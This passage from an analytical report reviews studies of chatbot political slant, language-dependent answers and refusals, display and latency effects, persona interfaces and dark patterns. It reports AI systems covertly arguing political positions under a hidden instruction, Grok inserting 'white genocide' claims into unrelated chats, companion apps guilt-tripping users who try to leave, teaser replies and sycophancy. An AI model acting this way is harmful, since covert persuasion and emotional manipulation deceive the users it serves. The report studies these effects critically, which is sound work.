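One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw that answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and people found them less biased and trusted them more. A one-line instruction could therefore change much of the slant, so the slant is a default that companies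 can adjust.

The study's great strength is that Democrats and Republicans agree, which partisan hostility can't easily explain. But readers can only judge how an answer seems to them. Hall acknowledges that they may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. They may also rate vague answers more favorably.

The methods can give very different impressions of the same company's models:

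| Test | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers compare answers (2025) | Strongest perceived left slant | Second strongest |
| Mirrored requests for help (November 2025) | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Answers of up to 30 words (June 2026) | Left-leaning arguments only in 80% | More often purely left than purely right |
| Swedish writing tasks (2026) | Mostly neutral texts | Outlier on migration, crime and gender |
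| Naming one candidate (October 2026) | 97% Democratic | 92% Republican |

The results disagree partly because the tests covered different model versions and partly because they measured different things. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, but The Decoder reports that its successor, Opus 4.8, gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the *Post*. Both results can be right, because a model may help either side equally well when asked to argue a case and still lean left when someone simply asks a question. An audit of defaults should therefore use open questions as well as mirrored requests, let the answers run to their normal length, and collect them from the product that people use.

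### The same question in Russian

The default answer can also depend on the user's language. Ghosh and colleagues summarise a study by Urman and Makhortykh of how chatbots answer questions about Russian politics. Google's Bard (now Gemini) declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. It also made more false claims about Russia's government in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

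The seemingly neutral refusals to answer had an uneven effect, because Russian speakers got less information about their own president than English speakers did. This doesn't show that Google wanted to protect Putin, since the company may have feared spreading errors in a language where the chatbot made more of them. The false answers in Ukrainian also suggest that quality varied by language, because a plan to please the Kremlin would hardly explain them. Gemini has changed greatly since it was called Bard, so anyone citing the result today should first repeat the questions.

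Buyl and colleagues found that the models were relatively favourable to people associated with support for Russia or the Soviet Union when answering in Russian, and to people associated with human rights, peace and equality when answering in English, French and Spanish. A company that tests for slant only in English may therefore miss slant in the answers most of the world's users get.

### Whether an answer can be neutral

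Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality is a sensible goal, arguing that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks a democracy should let opposing views compete openly instead of playing down their differences. They would prefer companies to disclose their design choices and many different models to compete, rather than a legal duty to be neutral, which a government could abuse. Hall also sees some merit in models with different politics, but worries that people will choose an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

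Some answers may be more slanted than others. Testing for this with a mirrored pair of prompts, which make the same request for opposing sides, doesn't require defining a neutral point, only checking that both sides got the same quality of help. The harder problem is that equal treatment is itself a value, and sometimes a bad one. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, giving each side three paragraphs would misrepresent the evidence, an error known as false balance. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should offer several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", so somebody at the company has to decide which questions those are, and that decision can be political.

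Balanced answers can also favour the status quo. In the death penalty study, a Google model's neutral answer ended with the statement that "states remain divided on its use". That is accurate, but it gives readers no reason to want change. Hall says there is "no clean solution" and advises companies to decide which values they won't be neutral about.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Schaul reports that the order made Democrats fear a tilt to the right. The order covers only what agencies buy, but it could also affect the models the public uses, because a company may not want to maintain two versions. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in guidance to put these principles into contracts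 and to collect documents from sellers, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model.

Such documents can show what a company told its model to do, but not whether the answers are neutral. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall criticised the administration's campaign against ideological bias for offering no way to define or measure such bias, and no safeguard against censorship. The lack of a definition or measure matters because a seller could pass one of the tests above and fail another with the same model.

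Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's even-handedness test as a response to that campaign. The timing fits that account but is weak evidence of motive, because Anthropic had been publishing assessments of political bias since February 2025, five months before the order.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A slant in a chatbot's answers can change what people think, at least when they consult it about a political decision. In an experiment at the University of Washington, Democrats and Republicans made such decisions with help from ordinary ChatGPT, a liberal version or a conservative one. Members of both parties who were given a biased version moved towards its side.

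In that experiment, as in most research on AI and persuasion, the researchers asked people to discuss a political topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it also argues a political case.

They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

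- The *stealth* group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone.
- The *control* group (1,106) had the same chatbot without that instruction.
- The *single-conversation* group (632) also had the ordinary chatbot, but finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

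Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and automation. They secretly instructed the chatbot to add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation, and only where those sentences fitted. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

The openings were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

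| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the percentage points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden argument's effect on attitudes barely passed the planned statistical test, and the 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero. The researchers also devised the percentage-point comparison after the experiment, counting supporters as votes for the payment and everyone else as votes against it.

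The rarity of hidden arguments explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received at least one hidden argument because of the instruction, and it was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats offered more openings got more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short. The sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

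Even so, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to call the chatbot biased or think it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, but they didn't use it any less during the study.

The tenfold gap between the two methods may overstate the difference in lasting influence. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. They cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth method's effect was so small, and nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted. In an earlier trial on the same service, people discussed social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

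### What this does to claims of slow influence

In the experiment, eight weeks of brief arguments on an issue chosen to be easy to influence barely changed anyone's views, and the weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. This is good evidence against one version of a claim critics often make, that a chatbot can gradually shift its users' politics through small nudges that add up. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that AI's strong results in persuasion studies have carried over into the world. That is weaker evidence against the claim, because a small shift spread over millions of people would be hard to detect without an experiment.

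Velez and colleagues point out that even a small average effect could decide a close election. They also used a deliberately restrained instruction, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. But stronger persuasion would be easier to detect. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets quickly reported it. Outsiders could find much subtler changes by sending the same prompts every week, since hidden persuasion has to appear in the replies.

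The slant that auditors find in default answers differs from the arguments tested in the experiment in several ways. It appears when users raise politics themselves, so the chatbot doesn't need an opening to bring the subject up. Such conversations are uncommon but not negligible. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which about 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues in one week of September 2026. A default slant can also affect every political topic at once, through word choice and omissions as well as arguments, and it can last for years. The experiment covered only eight weeks of arguments about a single policy, so it can't show whether a default slant changes what people regard as common sense, which is what critics usually mean by ideology.

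The experiment also gave people arguments against their own views. A chatbot that leans left or right by default gives many of its users answers that match their views, but no group in the study had a chatbot that quietly confirmed what they already believed.

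## Testing a design against an alternative

Velez and colleagues could measure the effect of hidden political arguments because they had a control group. Researchers can test a greeting, a button or a habit of phrasing in the same way. They change one element, keep everything else the same, randomly assign people to a version, and compare what the two groups do. In a commutation test, by contrast, the analyst only imagines the change and judges what it would mean.

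### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether closing offers keep people talking, and shows them to only one of two groups.

Apart from the offer, the two versions of the reply have to match word for word. If the researcher instructed the model to stop making offers, it might also write shorter or cooler replies, and nobody could tell which change mattered. A safer method is to have the model write a reply with an offer, then delete the offer for half the users. This works cleanly only for the first reply, because the conversations diverge once users respond. The clearest outcome to measure is therefore what users do next, such as whether they ask a second question.

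The researcher has to choose at random which users see the offer. If users could turn offers off themselves, many of those who did might be in a hurry and would have sent fewer messages anyway. Random assignment roughly balances the share of hurried people in the two groups, along with differences the researcher never thought to measure. The researcher should usually randomize people rather than replies, because someone who sees offers in half their chats may also behave differently in the other half.

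Researchers should record what people do as well as what they say. They can log whether someone asks another question, opens a source to check the answer, or comes back the following week. They can also use a questionnaire to ask whether people liked the reply or felt pushed. The answers may not match the behavior, because someone can find an offer irritating and still accept it.

The researcher should also choose the main outcome before looking at the data. If a study measures 20 outcomes and the design affects none of them, about one would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

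### How many people a test needs

Small effects need large experiments. Suppose 23% of users ask a second question and the researcher wants to detect a fall to 21%. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.23 and 0.21. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the change had no effect, only 5% of such experiments would report one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, 80% of such experiments would detect it. The result is:

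n = 7.84 × (0.1771 + 0.1659) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,700

The experiment therefore needs about 13,400 people in total. Halving the difference between the shares roughly quadruples the number needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting a fall from 23% to 22% would take about 27,000 people per group, while detecting a fall from 23% to 13% would take about 230.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can detect very small effects, but a university team with 100 people in each group could reliably detect a fall from 23% only if it reached about 9% or lower. If a small study finds no clear difference, the design may still have an effect that matters.

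The formula also requires independent observations. Ten conversations from one person provide less information than ten from different people. If each user contributes ten conversations, and conversations by the same user have a correlation of 0.2 on the outcome, the experiment needs 2.8 times as many conversations as the formula gives (1 + 9 × 0.2).

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

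In March 2026, a public chatbot service unintentionally began running a test of this kind. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used the service's records to find out whether the way an answer appears on the screen changes how people judge it.

On compar:IA, a service of the French Ministry of Culture, a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can vote for one or declare them equal, and the models' names appear only afterwards. Researchers and companies use votes like these to rank models, assuming that people are judging the text.

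Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. To save money, compar:IA started storing answers for reuse. When a visitor repeated an opening prompt that a model had recently answered, the software randomly showed either a fresh answer, streamed as usual, or a stored one. The programmers meant the stored answers to appear gradually too, but a bug cut the pauses short. The typical stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh one.

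There were reasons to expect either version to do better. compar:IA's designers had written that faster responses might seem more fluent or reliable. But Buell and Norton found in 2011 that people valued a travel site more when it showed the search in progress while they waited, an effect known as the labour illusion. Streaming might similarly make an answer seem to have taken more work.

Chen and colleagues found that stored answers competing with fresh ones won only 22% of decisive votes, those in which the visitor picked a winner. Comparing answers to the same prompt, they estimated that showing an answer at once lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 34.

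They also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. On average, the same text won 57% of those votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters could attach descriptions to their choice. When a text appeared all at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, even though any mistakes in the text were the same both times.

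The 25.8 points apply only to people who picked a winner. More than 60% of the conversations with repeated prompts ended without a vote, and many of the votes were ties. Across all these conversations, fresh answers won about 11% of the time and lost about 11% of the time. Answers shown at once won 1.5 percentage points less often and lost 2.3 points more often.

### What the random draw can establish

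compar:IA randomly chose between a stored and a fresh answer to the same question from the same model. Without that random choice, the comparison would prove little. A service can reuse an answer only when someone repeats a question, and repeated questions tend to be short and simple, so stored answers might have lost because of the questions rather than because they were stored.

Chen and colleagues checked that the draw had worked. For the same model and prompt, stored and fresh answers differed in length by only about 1% and went to visitors with similar experience of the site at similar times of day. The researchers also had to compare answers from the same week, because the share of repeated prompts that got a stored answer rose from 42% to 74% in early April. If they had pooled all the weeks, they might have mistaken a change in the visitors for an effect of the display.

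A stored answer might also look bad only because the one beside it is still being written. Visitors could give each answer a thumbs-up, so this explanation could be tested by comparing how often they did. Fresh answers beside other fresh answers got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. For stored answers, the rate was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower beside another stored answer. The contrast therefore explains only part of the penalty.

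Comparing identical texts gives weaker evidence of cause than the draw does. The software could store a text only after showing it fresh, so the streamed version always came first, and different visitors compared the text with different competing answers. Still, the comparison rules out the possibility that stored answers lost because of their wording.

The results may not apply to every kind of question or user. The draw covered only prompts that people repeated, such as a request for the capital of France, and ten prompts account for 62% of its answers. Many of compar:IA's visitors are students, and most speak French. Someone reading a long, unique answer about a medical problem might react differently.

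The experiment also doesn't explain why people preferred streaming. Gradual text may suggest speech, as So and colleagues interpret it, but it may also look like effort or be easier to follow. Showing the whole answer at once removes all three possible causes, so the comparison can't separate them. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people see an answer unfold at a readable pace and others see most of it arrive in a final burst. The researcher would tell half of each group that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If that information weakened the preference, people were probably giving credit for effort.

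The case also shows that a design can have effects its makers did not intend. According to a note in compar:IA's code, the pauses were there "to mimic real streaming behavior", so the programmers wanted stored answers to look like fresh ones. The instant display was an accident, and its effect on votes was the opposite of what the service's designers had predicted, so a critic who inferred their intentions from the votes would have been wrong.

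### What waiting costs

The same researchers tested whether it matters how long a streamed answer takes. Difficult questions take longer to answer and may also lead to more follow-up questions, so a simple comparison of fast and slow answers would be misleading. They measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for its model and length. They then looked at days when a model was slow for everyone because its provider was congested. Visitors have no control over congestion, so it can substitute for randomly assigned delays, provided that it affects people only through the wait.

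The analysis covered 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed. Slower answers were no more likely to win votes, and the 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. But doubling the wait lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from 23.1%. The estimate based on congestion was similar but much less precise, and only just distinguishable from zero.

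Nearly all the loss came from the longest waits. Among the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, speed made little difference. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was almost two minutes, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to ask another question than in the fastest tenth.

People visit compar:IA to compare models, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on everyday ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. They analysed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025 and compared models that people used within the same hour. Slower replies again made users less likely to send another message. The average chance of another message was 39.2%, and it fell by 1.8 percentage points when congestion made the wait roughly 2.7 times as long.

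The WildChat check is large, but its congestion estimate is clear only for the old GPT-3.5 models, not for the GPT-4 generation or for the first reply in a conversation. The estimate gives some support to the unnamed source who blamed slow answers for ChatGPT's lower daily use before OpenAI withdrew the router, though asking fewer follow-up questions is different from leaving a product.

The arena results also show why researchers need to measure more than one outcome. A vote compares two answers, so it can't measure the effect of a delay that slows both. Tan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a laboratory experiment cited by Chen and colleagues, in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an answer to begin. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful, but the delay made no difference to participants' recorded behaviour. Collecting only votes in the arena,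 or only ratings in the laboratory, would have missed part of the result.

A drop in follow-up questions is also hard to interpret. People may stop asking because the wait annoyed them or because the answer was all they needed, so the questions they didn't ask may not have mattered much to them.

### The case against a single answer

Streaming is a small feature that a programmer can switch off. It is much harder to isolate the fact that chatbots usually give one answer in one voice. Ghosh and colleagues, in their paper on what might replace chatbots, argue that this form lowers users' agency. By agency they mean people's ability to direct their dealings with AI, judge the results, and influence how companies develop and use it. The argument has five steps:

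1. A search engine lists several sources, but a chatbot usually gives one reply, which includes some facts and views and leaves out others.
2. The reply reads as objective and complete, so users don't notice what it leaves out.
3. Another chatbot may not help, because models often give similar replies. When Jiang and colleagues asked models from several companies for a metaphor for time, they kept getting one of the same two answers.
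4. To find a missing view, users have to suspect that it exists and write a prompt that brings it out.
5. As a result, chatbots steer people towards popular views and gradually weaken their ability to find others.

Anyone can check the first step by using a chatbot. The later steps depend on what users notice and do, which Ghosh and colleagues did not test in an experiment.

The weakest part of the argument is the link between one reply and one view, because a single reply can contain several views. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave more than one, even in the very short answers that *The Washington Post* tested. Users can also ask for the opposing case in one sentence. Ghosh and colleagues could fairly respond that users still have to think of asking, just as they have to know about a setting before they can change it.

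A search engine's list of links displays more sources than a chatbot's answer, but the search engine still chooses their order, and a user may read only the top one. To show that chatbots reduce the range of views people encounter, researchers would have to measure what users read in each case, not just what appears on the screen.

### Several personas at once

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that chatbots offer several perspectives on questions without a single right answer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review that shares an author with their paper, turns this suggestion into a design. In its mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the same question side by side. The same model would usually write all four answers. Users could change how many personas appear and how much they differ. The review draws on role-playing games for a suitable number of personas,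 using those in which the player controls a party, typically of three to five characters.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues argue that a single finished answer discourages people from thinking, narrows their political views and hides cultural differences. They expect this design to address all three harms. They accept that training data and the people who rate replies also contribute, but think the harms reach users through the single answer. Users shown several answers would have to compare them and reach their own conclusion.

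No one has yet compared this design with an ordinary chatbot over weeks of real use. The review relies on experiments with related designs, which support some parts of the argument more strongly than others.

*Socratic chatbots* ask questions instead of giving answers. According to the review, Xi and colleagues tested one with 94 university students, who got higher marks for their research projects and higher scores for reflective thinking than students with an ordinary chatbot. Favero and colleagues also reported better results, but their students were simulated, so this shows little about how people respond. The study with real students is reasonable evidence that withholding a finished answer can help people learn. It doesn't show that using several personas would help, because a Socratic chatbot has only one.

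Prompts to reflect work in a similar way. Singh and colleagues interrupted people who were searching with AI and asked them to think about their own reasoning. These people explored more topics and asked more critical questions than those who weren't interrupted. The prompts worked with only one voice, which suggests that companies could get some of the benefit by adding an occasional question to an ordinary chatbot.

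Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a creativity tool that didn't use AI. The ChatGPT users' ideas were more similar to one another's. Each person's own ideas were just as varied, so someone working alone would have no way of noticing the similarity.

That finding supports the concern about sameness, but it doesn't show that the single voice is responsible, because the two tools differed in many ways and the other one was designed to encourage varied ideas. If people's ideas converged because they were all using the same model, four personas from that model might give everyone the same four sets of ideas. The review describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which several AI agents with different roles discussed a problem and produced more original ideas than a single agent playing each role in turn. Giving one model four personas may therefore not be enough to prevent sameness.

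### When several agents agree

A group of chatbots can also put pressure on people. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the person's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. The researchers kept the content of the discussion the same and changed only the number of agents, so the experiment comes close to changing a single element.

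People changed their opinions more with several agents than with one. They moved towards the agents' view when the agents disagreed with them, and their views became more extreme when the agents agreed. They also felt more pressure to fit in. Five agents had no more effect than three, and some people reacted against the group of five by rejecting its arguments. But each condition had about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between three agents and five.

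Song and colleagues gave all the agents in a discussion the same stance to test whether a united group would influence people. In their review, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues misread the experiment, describing the agents as having "distinct stances" and taking the result as support for presenting several perspectives. The result is evidence for a danger they also recognise, that personas that appear independent but agree with each other could be more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot.

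That danger is greater if one model writes all the parts, because the personas share the same training. Their agreement adds almost no evidence that the answer is right, whereas agreement among three people can be evidence because they may have reached their views separately. A user who treats the personas as independent sources would give the answer too much weight.

### What a test of personas would need

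Several steps between the proposed design and its benefits remain untested:

- Users may not read all the personas. They could go straight to the one they expect to agree with, particularly if its name is a clue.
- Reading several views may not lead to better judgement. It could also leave people confused, or convinced that a settled question is open.
- Any benefit may fade. The review warns that users could learn to predict the Skeptic's objections and stop paying attention to them.
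- The personas may add nothing to a single reply that covers the same views.

An experiment with three groups could test the last of these directly. On a question such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, the first group would get a reply that argues for one view. The second would get one reply covering four views. The third would get the same four views in the same words, each under the name of a persona. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of including more views, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the personas.

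The researcher could record which parts people opened and whether they looked anything up, then ask them a week later to explain the strongest argument against their own position. This would measure informed judgement, which is one part of agency as Ghosh and colleagues define it. Their definition also includes people's influence over how companies build AI, which this test couldn't measure and a change to a chat window is unlikely to provide.

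Another drawback is the extra reading. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't need a Philosopher's view. Ghosh and colleagues limit their suggestion to questions with several reasonable answers, so software would have to decide which questions qualify. That decision involves value judgments, as it does with balanced political answers.

### A chatbot against a dashboard

Some critics would rather replace the chat window. In factories, the main alternative is a dashboard, a screen of charts and tables that managers search for themselves. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a study of 134 people who make decisions in manufacturing and related industries.

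Each participant used either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard to examine the same invented factory data. The software assigned people to a tool partly at random and partly to balance the groups' data skills and experience with each tool. Everyone did three tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard |
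|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

On average across the three tasks, neither tool was clearly faster or more accurate. The chatbot's clearest advantage was speed on the easiest task. People also found the work less demanding with the chatbot. Figliè and colleagues' estimates show that this advantage remained on the hardest task, at less than half its size on the easiest, although they write in one passage that it disappeared.

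The pattern is consistent with how the two screens are laid out. A dashboard keeps many figures in view for comparison, while a chat pushes earlier answers up the screen. That matters little when someone needs one number, but more when they have to combine several. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the chat's shrinking advantage could also come from practice with the dashboard.

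After each task, the researchers also asked people how likely they would be to act on what the tool had told them. The groups hardly differed in their willingness to rely on the tool alone or after a colleague's second opinion. People were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first check the information with another analytical tool. Only one of the three questions showed this difference, and the researchers hadn't predicted which tool would do better, so another study should replicate the result before anyone depends on it.

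These answers are evidence against the claim that a conversational form makes people trust a system more. They don't rule it out, because 134 people are too few to exclude a modest difference, and saying you would rely on a tool is different from relying on it. The analysis also leaves out 100 of the 234 people who entered the main study, for reasons including quitting, running out of time, breaking the instructions, failing checks and having technical problems. If more people quit with one tool than with the other, the remaining groups would be less comparable.

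A smaller study by the same team, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), gave a different impression. In it, 20 people, mostly computer science students, used both tools and were then interviewed. They rated the chatbot more useful, and most said they would choose it when they needed speed or a direct answer. When they needed confidence, 18 would choose the dashboard, two said both and nobody picked the chatbot alone. Several said they wanted to see the underlying figures.

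The students and managers may have answered differently because of how they were questioned. The students compared two tools they had just used, which drew attention to what the chatbot lacked, while each manager saw only one tool and had nothing to compare it with. The students' answers also varied with the wording. When asked which interface they had more confidence in, eight chose the chatbot, eight chose the dashboard and four chose both.

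Both studies compare whole products, which helps a factory decide what to buy. But they can't show which part of the chatbot made a difference, because the tools differ in layout, wording, controls and how much they calculate for the user. A narrower test would give everyone the same chatbot and show half of them a chart of the underlying figures beside the answer.

To measure reliance itself, the researchers would also need to make some of the chatbot's answers wrong. They could then count how many people acted on the errors and how many looked at the chart first.

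## Deciding whether a design is manipulative

People who call a design "manipulative" claim that it has an effect, suggest that the effect is intended, and imply that the design wrongs the people it influences. Researchers disagree about which of these elements are essential, so an analyst should report whether each one is present.

### Four tests

Most definitions start by separating manipulation from persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes persuasion as able to work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. Manipulation often hides the influencer's aims, or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid that scrutiny. Four tests follow from this distinction:

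- *Deception.* Does the design create a false belief? An analyst can compare what the screen or reply tells users with what the product does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation.
- *Bypassing deliberation.* Does the design work by getting around people's ability to reason? This is an effect claim, so it needs evidence about users.
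- *Harm to the user's own aims.* Would the person have been better off without it? Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that this requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and that people also change without being manipulated.
- *Difficulty of refusal.* How much does it cost to say no? The cost can be extra steps in a menu, but it can also be social. Among the tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and threatening to sulk.

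Some writers add a fifth test, that the influence must be hidden. Carroll and colleagues note that people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. But the philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. Guilt trips support his objection, because they can work on people who recognise them. So a company can't fully answer a charge of manipulation by showing that users knew they were talking to a machine.

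### A switch, an offer and a warm tone

The clearest of three common cases is a consent switch that is already on, like the one in Anthropic's August 2025 pop-up. The pop-up truthfully disclosed the training, but a hurried user could believe that the large "Accept" button covered only the new terms. The switch bypassed that user's deliberation completely, because they didn't know they were making a choice. Anyone who noticed the switch could easily refuse. It harmed users who missed it and wanted privacy, because they gave up their chats, but not those who would have agreed anyway. A company could measure the problem by showing some users two equally prominent buttons with neither selected. If far fewer of them agreed, many of the people who "consented" through the switch probably hadn't made a decision.

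It is less clear whether a closing offer of help is manipulative. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, count follow-up questions and suggestions as a chatbot's version of infinite scrolling, the social-media design in which a page never ends. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, also regard excessive follow-up questions as a dark pattern. But when they wrote an example of a reply without a dark pattern, about which colour of light helps people sleep, they ended it with an offer to help set up the lights.

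The tests help to distinguish an ordinary closing offer from a teaser. An ordinary offer contains no falsehood, doesn't interfere with the user's reasoning and can be ignored without penalty. At most, the user spends some unplanned time. A teaser holds back part of an answer, so the user has to send another message to get it. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT reply that mentioned something interesting and added, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". The experiment on goodbyes suggests that this kind of curiosity keeps people chatting. An analyst should therefore judge each closing offer by its wording.

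A warm tone is the hardest of the three to judge. "Happy to help" deceives almost nobody, but Replika's promise of "a companion that truly cares" describes a capacity that Joshi and colleagues say the product doesn't have. People in Yazan and colleagues' experiment also accepted wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. But many users want a friendly manner and would consider its removal harmful. They can often turn it down in the settings, though that does little for someone who hasn't noticed its influence. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit a person's bond with a product. The term suggests a reasonable place to draw the line, since warmth is much easier to call manipulative when the product uses the bond to get something, such as a subscription or a longer session.

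### The 37 patterns

Joshi and colleagues published a report in May 2026 for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit. It lists 37 dark patterns that chatbots have or could have.

To compile the list, they collected dark patterns that researchers had already named in websites, games, social media and other products, then removed those that didn't fit a chatbot. For each remaining pattern, they worked out what it might look like in a conversation and looked for examples in news reports, published research and their own test chats. Finally, they sorted the patterns into five groups. The counts below treat paired names, such as "auto-play / infinite scroll", as two patterns.

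| Group | Patterns | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret, although staff may read chats |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black "Keep chatting" button, while the way out was plain text reading "This was helpful" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Replika rewarded people for logging in on consecutive days |
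| False social and emotional connection | 7 | The companion app Cute AI begged a user not to "leave cruelly" |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Replika sent a blurred "romantic selfie" that the user could see only by paying |

The five examples come from real products, but not every pattern on the list does. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments, for example by showing them ads when their self-esteem is low. They had not seen a chatbot demand payment to keep something the user already had, such as stored memories. They describe confusing price tiers and harvesting users' contacts mostly as things a company could do. Anyone who cites the report for "37 dark patterns in chatbots" should check whether anyone has observed the pattern they are discussing.

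Even an observed example shows only that the behaviour can happen. The researchers say that replies vary and that their test chats are indicative rather than reproducible. Some of the examples are also unconvincing. The researchers use the name "Privacy Zuckering", after Facebook's founder, for prompting people to share more than they intended. In their example, a user asked about furniture for a certain style of home, and ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, as a human designer would. Another pattern, "safety blackmail", means demanding extra data from someone under pressure, but in the example ChatGPT offered to interpret a user's lab results and advised leaving out names and ID numbers.

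The list is most useful as a checklist for a walkthrough. It can't show how common the patterns are, and it may miss tactics that only a chatbot could use because the researchers started from older products, though they did add some that are specific to language models, such as sycophancy.

Joshi and colleagues think companies should never target vulnerable moments, slip in purchases or play on users' emotions to influence their decisions. Other patterns on the list, such as role-play and daily rewards, may be what a user wants, and become worrying mainly in combination. For example, a user may enjoy an affectionate companion until the company uses that affection to sell an upgrade.

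Their recommendations to designers cover four areas:

- *Privacy.* Collect only what the service needs, and leave training and personalisation off until users turn them on. Give people time to change their settings or delete data before new terms apply.
- *Autonomy.* Let conversations end, make deletion simple, and show people how much time they spend.
- *Emotion.* Avoid guilt and simulated distress when users leave. Offer a version without social and emotional features, possibly as the default. Publish independent measurements of sycophancy.
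- *Money.* Label paid content clearly, explain what each plan includes before people subscribe, and keep talk of the user's bond with the chatbot out of sales messages.

Following the advice on leaving and on paid content would have almost no downside for users. An unemotional default is more debatable, because people who like a friendly chatbot but never open the settings would not get one. That default also reflects values, and a company would need to test whether it improves people's decisions.

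### How users see the patterns

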